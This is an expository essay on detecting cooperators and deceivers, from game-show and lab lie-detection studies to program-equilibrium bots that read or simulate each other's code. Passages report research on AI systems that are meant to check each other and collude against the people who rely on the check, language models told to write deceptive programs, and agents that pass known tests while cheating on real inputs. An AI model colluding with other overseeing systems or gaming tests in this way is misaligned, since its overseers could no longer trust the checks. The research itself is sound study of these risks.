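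What contestants say may reveal more than how they look. In *Malleable Lies*, Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019) studied a British show of the same kind. They sorted contestants' statements by whether they were explicit and whether they were conditional. "I will split" is explicit and unconditional, "I'll split if you do" is conditional, and "I'm not a greedy person" only implies an intention. Contestants who made conditional or implicit statements were less likely to cooperate. The researchers' explanation is that people dislike lying, so someone who plans to take the money prefers a statement he can later claim was true.

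This creates a problem for conditional cooperators. "I'll split if you do" accurately describes their disposition, but defectors favour statements of that kind. Rose would be more convincing if she promised outright to cooperate, although that would describe her less accurately. If listeners learned to trust only outright promises, exploiters would have a stronger reason to make them.

People are not much better at detecting lies in general. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined more than 200 reports and found that people believed 61 per cent of truths and 53 per cent of lies. In many of these experiments the speakers had little to lose by being caught, but the television studies suggest that higher stakes do not make liars easy to detect.

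People miss some of the information available to them. In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, a 2023 working paper, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy asked people to watch contestants on the British show talk and then predict what they would do. People had limited success, and algorithms did significantly better. An algorithm's warnings influenced viewers more when they appeared before the video than after it, when viewers had already formed an opinion. The algorithms had learned from contestants who were not trying to deceive an algorithm, so they might not do as well once exploiters knew which words to avoid.

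### Promises that change behaviour

Promises can increase cooperation without helping anyone recognise a cooperator. In one version of the experiments by Frank and colleagues, students talked for up to ten minutes without making promises about the game. Students who had up to 30 minutes, still without promises, were about 9 percentage points less likely to defect, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who had up to 30 minutes and were allowed to make promises were 33 points less likely to defect than the ten-minute group. Economics students defected 60 per cent of the time across all versions, but only 29 per cent of the time when promises were allowed, nearly the same rate as other students.

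A promise could increase cooperation by changing what the speaker wants to do or expects from others. Either way, a larger share of people cooperate, so trusting a stranger becomes safer even for someone who cannot tell cooperators from exploiters.

The trust game can be used to study a single player's promise. In Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe's experiment, first players sent about half of their $10 to second players. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the second players returned slightly less than the first players had sent. *Predictable and predictive emotions* describes a later version in which the second player first promises to return money. The promise is not binding, but the first player sees it before deciding whether to invest.

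Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg (2006) used a simpler game in *Promises & Partnership*. Player A can stay out, in which case both players get $5, or enter a partnership with player B, who then chooses whether to make an effort. If he does, he gets $10, and A has a 5/6 chance of getting $12 and otherwise gets nothing. If he doesn't, he gets $14 and A gets nothing. When A gets nothing, she therefore cannot tell whether B made no effort or she was unlucky.

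If B makes an effort with probability h, A expects $10h from entering, so she should enter only if h is above one-half. When the players could not communicate, 44 per cent of the B players made an effort. When B could first send A a written message, 67 per cent did, and the share of A players who entered rose from 56 to 74 per cent. The messages therefore raised A's average payoff from entering from $4.40 to $6.70, making it worthwhile for her to enter. Player A could benefit from B having written a message even if she entered without reading it.

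This helps cooperation but not Gauthier's argument. He needs people to recognise cooperators, so that cooperators do better than exploiters. If making a promise leads many people to be more honest, but listeners trust those it doesn't change just as much, the remaining exploiters do better than before because more people trust them.

### Comparing people with the theory

To compare these results with Gauthier's condition, suppose a conditional cooperator trusts a share a of cooperators and a share b of exploiters, and cooperates with everyone she trusts. With the cap payoffs, trusting someone costs her 1/3 and gives him 2/3. If cooperators make up a share r of the population, she gains ra/3 per meeting from other cooperators, relative to mutual defection, and loses (1 − r)b/3 to exploiters. An exploiter gains 2rb/3. She does better than he does when

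a/b > (1 + r)/r.

The right-hand side is the same as in Gauthier's inequality, but a is the chance that one person trusts another, while his p is the chance that two people trust each other. Experiments measure individual predictions, so this version is easier to test.

| Judges | Cooperators trusted (a) | Defectors trusted (b) | a/b | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who talked for 30 minutes and could make promises (1993) | 89% | 60% | 1.5 | 2.4 |
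| Students after unannounced small talk (Manson and colleagues) | 58% | 57% | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Video viewers who did not know about the game (Manson and colleagues) | 58% | 48% | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The figures for the last two rows are estimates from published totals, and the required ratio is calculated as if everyone who cooperated were a cooperator. No group comes close to that ratio. The students of 1993 did best, but to reach it they would have had to trust no more than 38 per cent of defectors. At their actual rates, a conditional cooperator would earn about $1.50 per game and an exploiter about $1.88. Both would earn more than the $1 they would get if everyone defected.

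The combined result of the six experiments, an odds ratio of 2.2, leads to the same conclusion. At that ratio, judges who trust half of all defectors trust about 69 per cent of cooperators, so a/b is only about 1.4. To raise a/b to 2, the minimum in any population with these payoffs, judges would have to trust fewer than 8 per cent of defectors. They would then trust only about 16 per cent of cooperators and lose most of the benefits of cooperation.

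The selfish subjects in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments likewise earned more than conditional cooperators, even though subjects predicted one another's behaviour better than chance.

The comparison with Gauthier's condition, however, depends heavily on the payoffs. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 0.9, mutual defection 0.1, exploiting 1 and being exploited 0. With the trust rates of 1993, in a population where 74 per cent cooperate, conditional cooperators would average about 0.61 and exploiters 0.50. Conditional cooperators would stay ahead as long as they made up more than about a quarter of the population. The students' judgement was therefore good enough for dealings in which cooperation is very valuable and cheating adds little. The students who made small talk could not tell the types apart, so conditional cooperators among them would not do better than exploiters under any payoffs.

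To avoid losing money on average in the trust game, Alice needs at least five in six, or about 83 per cent, of the borrowers she trusts to turn out honest. Of the people the 1993 students trusted, 81 per cent cooperated. If Alice judged borrowers as well as the students judged each other, and 74 per cent of the group were honest, she would lose about $3,000 on an average loan. If only half the group were honest, she would lose about $28,000.

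### What the comparison leaves out

Players in these experiments had to play with whoever was in their group. Outside the laboratory, Rose can often choose among several partners or walk away. Sparks and colleagues found some evidence that people were more confident when their predictions were right. Someone who dealt only with the partners she felt surest about might therefore do better than her average accuracy suggests. The researchers also asked players whom they would prefer to play with again, and found slight evidence that people favour partners they expect to cooperate. But this evidence is weak because the players' answers had no consequences.

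Predicting that someone will cooperate also differs from deciding to trust them. Players tended to predict too much cooperation, which Sparks and colleagues think might be sensible if missing a good partner is worse than meeting a bad one. In a single game with the cap payoffs, both mistakes reduce a player's payoff by the same amount. People may be applying a habit that suits long relationships, where a willing partner can bring benefits for years but a cheat can exploit them only once.

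Finally, the exploiters in these experiments were amateurs, mostly students who had half an hour or less to win over a stranger, with a few dollars at stake. A person who makes a living by deception has more practice, and his victims may meet him only once. But unlike laboratory subjects, he may have past victims who could warn others.

### An intention for one game or a lasting disposition?

All the prisoner's dilemma experiments compare a prediction with a choice, but Gauthier's argument is about dispositions, which choices don't always reveal. If Rose is a conditional cooperator but wrongly takes Bill for an exploiter, she will defect against him. Bill may have correctly judged her to be a conditional cooperator and predicted that she would cooperate, but the experimenters will count his prediction as wrong. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be accurate judgements of character.

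The trust game is a cleaner test because the second player cannot defect out of suspicion. He already knows that the first player has trusted him when he decides what to return. The photograph studies used this game, so misplaced suspicion does not explain why the students in the larger, more recent study failed.

People's choices show some consistency. In the experiments by Frank and colleagues, 78 per cent of players treated both partners alike, and Manson and colleagues report more than 90 per cent. This could reflect a standing disposition or only a decision about one afternoon's game. Players made their two choices within minutes of each other, so we cannot tell from them whether someone would still honour an agreement months later, as Bob would have to.

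Announcing the game makes cooperators and exploiters easier to tell apart. When players know about the game and can make promises, a judge can succeed by noticing that someone is lying about it, without learning what he is like in general. Reed and colleagues found that players who smiled more while promising to cooperate were more likely to keep the promise than players who showed contempt. When players make small talk before an unannounced game, they have not yet had a chance to lie about it, so a judge has to rely on their character. Manson and colleagues found that judges had no skill in that setting.

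Some evidence points the other way. Fetchenhauer, Groothuis and Pradel (2010) claim that people can identify permanent altruistic dispositions from 20 seconds of behaviour. Masako Kikuchi and colleagues (1997) studied strangers who talked about neutral topics before an unannounced game, and found that only players who generally trusted other people made accurate predictions.

Hume's knave, who cheats selectively, is even harder to recognise, and Manson and colleagues have some data on people like him. They gave their students a questionnaire about callousness and manipulation, traits that psychologists call primary psychopathy and that ordinary people have to varying degrees. Students who scored high were less likely to cooperate with people who had interrupted them often or with whom they had found nothing in common, which the researchers interpret as selective defection against partners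 of little value. Their partners were no warier of them, and in one analysis, which allowed for the partners' own choices, expected more cooperation from high scorers than from others. That link weakened when the researchers added the four gestures to the analysis, so it needs repeating, but it fits the idea that a charming manner can conceal a readiness to cheat.

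## What changes when agents can read each other's programs?

People can hide a readiness to cheat behind a charming manner, because observers see the manner but have to guess the intention. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), programs can be fully transparent to one another in a way that humans cannot, because a program's code contains the instructions that determine its choice.

In a program game, Rose and Bill each write a program that decides for them whether to hand over a cap. Each program receives the other's code before it decides. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea in 2004. The program game is the limiting case of Gauthier's theory, in which cooperators can always recognise one another (p = 1) and exploiters can never deceive them (q = 0).

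### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's example program compares its partner's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. Because it only compares text, it avoids the endless loop that Danielson had to work around. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) and credit earlier versions to Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard (not the Nigel Howard who arranged strategies in levels).

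If Rose and Bill both submit CliqueBot, they get 2/3 each. If Bill submits anything else, Rose's program finds no copy of itself and defects, so he gets at most 1/3. The same is true for Rose, so the pair is an equilibrium. Defecting still gets a player more than cooperating, whatever the other side does, but Bill is choosing a program, and that choice affects what Rose's program does.

A submitted program runs as written, so it avoids Gauthier's difficulty about why an agent should still act on a disposition that has already brought its benefit. Even so, Barasz and colleagues note that the game theorist Ken Binmore, who in the 1980s discussed players exchanging complete descriptions of themselves, still rejected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational.

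Tennenholtz also proved a more general result, which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) describe in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Programs that compare code can sustain any payoffs that the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least what she could secure if the others did their worst to her. With the cap payoffs, this minimum is 1/3. Suppose Rose's program always hands over her cap and Bill's hands over his only 60 per cent of the time, and each defects if the other's code is not exactly as expected. Rose averages 0.4 and Bill 0.8, and neither can gain by switching. Full transparency therefore allows cooperation but doesn't ensure that it is fair or that it happens at all, since two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

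CliqueBot's weakness is that it rejects any program that differs from it at all. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment to the code. The comment doesn't affect how the program runs, but the original and the altered copy defect against each other. Suppose half the population uses CliqueBot, in ten equally common versions. Exploiters still cannot cheat any of them, but each CliqueBot cooperates with only a tenth of the others, so the CliqueBots' advantage over exploiters falls from 1/6 to 1/60 per meeting. A program could carry a list of acceptable partners, but its programmer would have to judge them all in advance.

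### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues next study FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its partner's code will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) analyse a version that checks only proofs of up to k characters, so that its search always ends. They call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and later work calls it DupocBot.

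An exploiter cannot cheat either version of FairBot if the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. FairBot cooperates only when it has proved that its partner will cooperate, so the partner does. Disguising the exploiter's code does not help, because a sound system cannot prove that the exploiter will cooperate when it won't.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved. This result is less obvious, because each cooperates if it can prove that the other will, so they might seem to wait for each other forever. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and gave them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95 per cent predicted that the proof search would fail and the programs would defect.

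The proof relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems that include ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true", it can also prove X. In this proof, X is the statement that Rose's FairBot and Bill's FairBot both cooperate.

1. Suppose X has a proof. Then there is a proof that Bill's program cooperates and a proof that Rose's does.
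2. Rose's program would find the proof about Bill's and cooperate, and Bill's would find the proof about hers and cooperate. X would therefore be true.
3. This reasoning uses only the two programs' code, so the formal system can carry it out. It can therefore prove that if X has a proof, X is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove X.
5. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

The argument behind Löb's theorem is short. Consider the sentence "If this sentence has a proof, both programs will cooperate." Suppose it has a proof. The system can then prove both the sentence and the fact that it has a proof. Together these give a proof that both programs will cooperate, which makes them cooperate. So if the sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate. That is what the sentence asserts, so we have proved it, and both programs cooperate.

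This settles the case of two conditional cooperators who wait for each other, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit their rules. FairBot differs because it cooperates only if it finds a proof that its partner will cooperate, and otherwise defects. A proof of mutual cooperation would therefore cause both programs to cooperate, but a proof of mutual defection would not cause either to defect.

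Critch and colleagues show how much this detail matters by reversing it in another program, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its partner will defect. Two copies of CUPOD with a large enough limit on proof length defect against each other, because the same argument produces a proof that both will defect. This happens even though CUPOD sounds more generous than DupocBot and never exploits anyone.

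FairBots can cooperate even if their programmers used different programming languages or, within limits, different proof systems. They can also cooperate without certainty. Critch and colleagues describe a version that cooperates with probability 0.95 if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with at least that probability. When two such programs meet, both cooperate at least 90 per cent of the time.

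### Refusing unconditional cooperators

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody. Barasz and colleagues regard this as wasteful and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its partner will cooperate with it and that its partner would defect against an unconditional defector. An unconditional cooperator doesn't meet the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it.

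The table gives each row program's payoff with the cap payoffs, assuming no limit on the length of proofs.

| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | Copy of itself | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| FairBot | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

FairBot gets the same payoffs as a constrained maximizer, and PrudentBot gets the same payoffs as a reciprocal cooperator, so the arguments for and against exploiting unconditional cooperators apply to them too. PrudentBot's test differs slightly from the reciprocal cooperator's. Rose had to judge what Bill would do if she defected, whereas PrudentBot checks how its partner treats a third program that always defects.

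FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because it finds no proof that the defector will cooperate. To verify this, PrudentBot must prove that no such proof exists. That amounts to proving that the proof system is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything. But Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Barasz and colleagues therefore let PrudentBot run this test in a stronger system, which takes the consistency of the original as an axiom.

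A program with a limit on proof length can extend its search, but a stronger proof system no longer solves the problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a PrudentBot of this kind. The program exploits unconditional cooperators as intended, but whether it cooperates with its own copy depends on how long a proof must be to show that a search of a given length fails, which is an unsolved problem.

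### Running the partner's program

Rose's program could instead run Bill's program and copy its choice, but two programs of this kind would run each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) avoids this with a program called ε-grounded FairBot. It cooperates with a small probability ε without running its partner's program, and otherwise runs that program and copies the result.

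Suppose ε is 0.05 and two copies of ε-grounded FairBot meet. Each run has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating without starting another, so the chain ends after 19 further runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that ran it copies this, and so on back to the start, so both players' programs always cooperate. However, ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with an unconditional defector 5 per cent of the time, which lowers its payoff by about 0.017 per meeting on average.

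With the cap payoffs, we can check that this is an equilibrium. If Bill submits a program that cooperates with probability y, Rose's cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)y, and Bill expects

1/3 + 2ε/3 + y(1 − 2ε)/3.

This rises with y as long as ε is below 1/2, so Bill does best by always cooperating. With ε at 0.05, he would lose 0.03 by defecting one time in ten. Hume's knave could gain from occasional cheating because his partners tolerated a small fault, but Rose's program matches almost every reduction in Bill's cooperation.

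Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, since it "starts" by cooperating and then copies what its partner did in the previous simulated round. He shows how to turn strategies for other repeated two-player games into single-round programs in the same way. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) adds that ε-grounded FairBot and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other and are also in equilibrium. The two players therefore do not need to agree on a method beforehand.

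With three players, the simulations may never end. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.9, each simulation starts 1.8 more on average. Simulating only one of the others, chosen at random, does not always sustain cooperation. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which players 2 and 3 each earn 6 if everyone cooperates, and either can raise its payoff to 11 by defecting alone. If player 2 defects, player 3 can reduce player 2's payoff to 8 by defecting in response. Player 1 must also fine player 2 to bring that payoff down to 5, which is low enough to deter it. But if player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect, player 1 cannot tell whether player 2 defected first or was responding to player 3.

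Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many simulated rounds they go through. Each program can then simulate all the others in every earlier round, and the process always ends. They prove that such programs can sustain any payoffs the players can produce, provided each player gets more than the minimum she could secure. Without shared random numbers, their programs still sustain more outcomes than Oesterheld's, but no simulation-based program can then sustain every outcome in Tennenholtz's result.

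They prefer simulation to proof partly because proving anything about a program such as a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, whereas another program can still run it. Oesterheld had earlier objected that searching for proofs could take too much computation. Critch and colleagues answered that proof need not be slow. Searching through strings in alphabetical order takes exponentially longer as the length of the proof grows, but two DupocBots that first try the proof of their own cooperation would finish almost immediately.

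### Eight programs in one population

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CUPOD, which Duclaux and colleagues call CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they left the question open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns one program into the other, which suggests they should make opposite choices, but the swap did not extend to the software that checks the proofs.

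Duclaux and colleagues therefore chose a proof system that treats the symbols for the two actions alike. Swapping the symbols throughout a proof then gives another valid proof of the same length, so when both programs have the same limit, their searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, which is impossible because nobody can exploit DupocBot. So both searches must fail, which means DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

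With the cap payoffs, DupocBot gets 1 and CupodBot gets 0. CupodBot can read all of its partner's code, but it finds no proof that the partner is about to exploit it, however high their shared limit.

Duclaux and colleagues then worked out the result of every pairing in a library of eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. Another, TitForTatBot, cooperates with exactly those programs in the library that cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. A program scores 3 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. The equilibria fall into three groups.

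| Chance that both cooperate | Average payoff | Programs the players use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | DupocBot, alone or with the unconditional cooperator, TitForTatBot or both |
| 11/18 | 3/2 | A mixture of the unconditional cooperator and two other programs |
| 0 | 0 | The unconditional defector, alone or with one other program |

DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, where both players use it at least one-ninth of the time. It is needed to deter defection. For example, if a share x of the population cooperates unconditionally and the rest use DupocBot, a defector earns 3x while everyone else earns 2, so defectors do better once x exceeds two-thirds. With the cap payoffs, the threshold would be one-half, as it was among constrained maximizers.

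To see which equilibrium a population might reach, Duclaux and colleagues started 1,000 simulated populations with random shares of the eight programs. Programs that earned more than average became more common. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. In 955 of them, the unconditional cooperator and TitForTatBot also survived.

This result depends somewhat on which programs are included. When Duclaux and colleagues added one program that cooperates with everyone except DupocBot and another that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5 per cent. The outcomes of two of DupocBot's pairings in the original library also depend on the unsolved problem about proof length, and if both turned out the other way, the share would be 95.9 per cent. The simulations leave out random drift, which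 could make unconditional cooperators common enough for defectors to return.

Duclaux and colleagues want to understand collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other. In that setting, mutual cooperation benefits the systems at the expense of the people relying on the check.

### Can an exploiter still feign?

If Rose uses DupocBot and her proof system is sound, Bill gains nothing by giving her a false assurance or imitating the style of an honest program. He also cannot submit a cooperative program and change his mind later. If he wants to make exceptions, as Hume's knave does, he has to write them into his code, and DupocBot will find no proof that he cooperates with it if one of them applies to it.

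However, all this assumes that Bill runs the program he shows. Suppose he shows Rose a DupocBot and then runs a program that keeps his cap. Her proof is correct, but it is about a program he didn't run. With the cap payoffs, cooperating on the basis of Bill's code is worthwhile only if he is more than 50 per cent likely to run it. Rose therefore still has to judge whether Bill is honest, but only about which program he will run. A third party could collect both programs and run them, but then Rose and Bill would both have to trust the third party.

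Critch and colleagues apply their results to institutions as well as software, assuming that each can see the other's true operating procedures. They imagine two organisations that inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, then sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate. If each has a policy of cooperating once it knows the other will, the statement is self-fulfilling and needs no enforcement. But organisations that cooperate only because they know too little to predict betrayal may start to defect when they open up to each other, as two CupodBots do. An organisation whose staff ignore its written rules could also mislead its partner, just as Bill could by swapping programs.

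An agent that reads another's program must also be able to find the relevant proof. A DupocBot limited to proofs of ten characters could prove nothing useful, so it would defect against everyone. Even with a generous limit, it rejects willing partners whose code is too complicated to analyse. Such failures reduce Gauthier's p but leave q at 0, because DupocBot never cooperates without a proof. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that the other agent will defect, so with a ten-character limit it would cooperate even with an unconditional defector and get nothing.

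### When language models write the programs

Reading code has proved difficult in practice. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), programs in a 2013 tournament received each other's code, but analysing it was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. The organisers of a later tournament instead gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents.

Large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, can read and write code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well they read it, giving models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asking whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84 per cent when every name in the code was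 scrambled. As in the experiments with people, the share of correct answers does not show how often the model mistook one type for the other. Models were also less accurate when strategies made random choices.

In the main experiment, copies of a model called Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds. A program received its opponent's code as input, and between stages each model could read the code its opponent had just used and rewrite its own. Some models had instructions only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

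The deceptive models did not do much better than their opponents. They and the pure score-maximisers exploited the cooperative models only moderately. According to another language model that classified the strategies, only the deceptive models often wrote programs that seemed designed to mislead the reader. Such programs might influence a language model, which relies on its own interpretation of the code, but they would not fool DupocBot, which relies on proof.

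The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The models still responded to their opponents, but by rewriting their programs between stages. In the prisoner's dilemma, they soon settled on simple variants of tit for tat.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average scores to calculate which type would spread in a population. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In a more complicated game of collecting coins on a grid, the pure score-maximisers always took over.

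These results are weak evidence about one-off dealings. The programs met for many rounds, so tit for tat could sustain cooperation without anyone reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also acknowledge that the models may have learned from the extensive writing on strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A closer test of program equilibrium would have each pair of programs play a single round and let neither author revise after seeing the other's code.

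## What if an agent sees only part of its partner's program?

Nobody can exploit DupocBot, because it reads its partner's whole program and cooperates only if it finds a proof that the partner will cooperate. Most partners don't reveal their whole program. The owner may keep the code private and let others know only what family of programs it belongs to or how it behaved in some trials. Such a program is translucent in Gauthier's sense, but in a model we can specify exactly what its partner sees.

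### Cooperating on a belief

Duclaux and colleagues extend their program game to this case, which they call partial transparency. Rose and Bill still submit programs from a list that both know, but instead of Bill's code, Rose's program receives a belief, which assigns a probability to each program Bill might have submitted. A fixed rule determines which belief each of Bill's possible programs produces. The game is fully transparent if the belief always assigns probability 1 to the program Bill actually submitted. If every program produces the same belief, Rose's program gets no information about which one Bill submitted.

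For each candidate, the program then works out whether it would cooperate if it were certain of facing that candidate. It adds up the probabilities of the candidates that pass this test and cooperates if the total reaches a set level, which Duclaux and colleagues call its caution. For DupocBot, a candidate passes if DupocBot can prove that the candidate would cooperate when certain of facing DupocBot.

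Suppose Rose submits DupocBot with a caution of 0.8. It receives a belief that gives 50 per cent to another DupocBot, 35 per cent to an unconditional cooperator and 15 per cent to an unconditional defector. The first two pass, and their combined probability is 0.85, which is above 0.8, so Rose's program cooperates. If Bill has in fact submitted the defector, he gets 1 and she gets 0, even though all her proofs are correct, because they are about programs that he did not submit.

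Even if Bill did submit a DupocBot, his program can defect while hers cooperates. The proof shows that his program would cooperate if it were certain about hers, but it too receives only a belief. If its information is worse than hers, its total may fall short of 0.8, and it will then defect.

An occasional loss of this kind may be worth accepting. If the belief is accurate and every candidate that passes cooperates, Rose expects 0.85 × 2/3, or about 0.57, from cooperating, compared with 1/3 from mutual defection. With the cap payoffs, a constrained maximizer would set her caution at about a half. But the belief in this model depends only on which program Bill submits, not on how common each program is. If everyone who could produce this belief switched to the defector, Rose's program would still assign the defector a probability of only 15 per cent. Gauthier's inequality avoids this mistake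 by including the share of cooperators in the population.

### Changes that the partner cannot see

Duclaux and colleagues also identify a condition under which partial information about programs does not help at all. A player has undetectable deviations if she can always change what her program does without changing the information her partner's program receives about it. More exactly, for any program she might submit, any belief it might receive and any action, there must be another program that takes that action on receiving that belief and looks the same to her partner's program as the original.

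If both players have undetectable deviations, the only outcomes of pure program equilibria are the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. "Pure" means that neither player chooses at random.

1. Suppose Rose's and Bill's programs are in equilibrium. Hers takes action A and his takes action B.
2. Let A* be the action that would give Rose the most in the original game if Bill took action B.
3. Because Rose has undetectable deviations, there is a program that takes action A* on the belief she receives and looks the same to Bill's program as her present one.
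4. If she submitted it, Bill's program would receive the same input as before and would still take action B. Rose would get the most she could get against B.
5. In equilibrium she cannot gain by switching programs. Action A must therefore already be a best response to B.
6. The same argument applies to Bill, so A and B are best responses to each other, which makes them a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

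Conversely, every pure Nash equilibrium of the original game remains available. If each player submits a program that takes the equilibrium action whatever it sees, neither gains by submitting a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection.

The proof treats the two players separately, so in the prisoner's dilemma, undetectable deviations by just one player are enough to rule out cooperation in any pure equilibrium. If Rose has such deviations, her program defects in every pure equilibrium. Bill's program then defects too, because he can always submit an unconditional defector and do better than by cooperating with a program that defects. The same reasoning applies to the trust game, except that only Bob's deviations matter. If he can switch from honouring a loan to keeping it without Alice noticing, she cannot safely lend. Alice's deviations don't need to be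 detectable, because she wants to lend to an honest borrower anyway.

A player has undetectable deviations only if enough of its programs look alike to its partner. In a game with two actions, each program must look the same as at least one other, so a player whose partner can tell every program apart has no undetectable deviations. The theorem does not cover players who can hide only some changes, and cooperation may or may not be possible for them.

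### Testing a program on known inputs

Duclaux and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a player who sees only how the partner's program behaves on a set of test inputs. Suppose Alice cannot read the code of Bob's agent but can watch it handle trial loans below $50,000. Bob can write an agent that repays every loan below $50,000 and keeps anything larger. It passes the same tests as an honest agent and then keeps Alice's $100,000. More trial loans below $50,000 would not reveal the difference.

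Testing can deter Bob only if his agent cannot tell the real loan from a test, an assumption Kovařík and colleagues made in their model of simulation. Suppose Alice draws the trial loans at random from the same range as the real one, and her program lends only if the agent is honest in every trial. An agent that cheats on a share s of loans passes n trials with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. If it passes, Bob earns an average of 20 + 80s thousand dollars, compared with 20 thousand from an honest agent.

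With three trials, Bob still does better with an agent that cheats a little than with an honest one. An agent that cheats 5 per cent of the time gives him about 20.6. With four trials, the same agent gives him about 19.5, and no other rate of cheating does better than honesty. A few random tests can therefore deter even a selective deceiver like Hume's knave, but if the tests use known inputs, he can still cheat on other inputs however many tests there are.

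This works partly because Alice's program fixes her response in advance. An agent that is honest 95 per cent of the time would still be worth lending to, so if Alice could reconsider after a failed trial, she might lend anyway. Bob could then cheat a little and still get the loan, as he could when Alice simulated an agent that left its decision to chance.

### How much transparency is enough?

The theorem covers an extreme case, so Duclaux and colleagues also ran an experiment with intermediate levels of transparency. They used the same eight programs and the same payoffs (3, 2, 0 and −1) as in their fully transparent experiment.

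Duclaux and colleagues generated the beliefs in two ways. Behavioural signals give more probability to programs that make the same choices as the partner's actual program against most of the eight possible opponents. Syntactic signals give more probability to programs with similar code. In both cases, they could vary how sharply the belief concentrated on the closest programs. They measured transparency by how much a random draw from the belief would reduce uncertainty about the partner's identity, on a scale from 0, where the draw gives no information, to 1, where it identifies the partner exactly.

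With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 gives mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. At this transparency, an agent is still about as unsure of its partner's program as if three programs were equally likely.

The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

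| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more transparency. DupocBot would cooperate with three of the eight programs: a copy of itself, the unconditional cooperator and TitForTatBot. If it has no information about its partner, these three have a total probability of 3/8, or 0.375. That is below every level of caution in the table, so it defects against everyone. When it meets a copy of itself, more transparency raises the total, which must rise further to reach a caution level of 0.8 than one of 0.5. At a caution of 1, DupocBot needs full transparency, because even a tiny probability on a program it rejects stops it from cooperating.

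Which type of signal works better depends on how cautious the programs are. Less cautious programs can cooperate at lower transparency if they see how similar their code is, while programs with a caution of 0.8 or 0.9 do better if they see how similar their behaviour is.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, but no simulated population ended in it once full cooperation was possible. Below the thresholds, nearly all populations ended in mutual defection. The exceptions occurred in three narrow ranges of low transparency with behavioural signals, where the populations kept cycling among four programs and both partners cooperated about 20 per cent of the time.

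### What the thresholds depend on

The sharp jump at 0.48 partly reflects the rule that the programs follow. Each program is more similar to itself than to any of the other seven, so the partner's actual program always gets the largest share of the belief. A program that picked the likeliest candidate would identify its partner correctly at any transparency above 0. The eight programs instead add up probabilities over all the candidates. The thresholds therefore show how clear a belief has to be under this rule, not the least information that could support cooperation.

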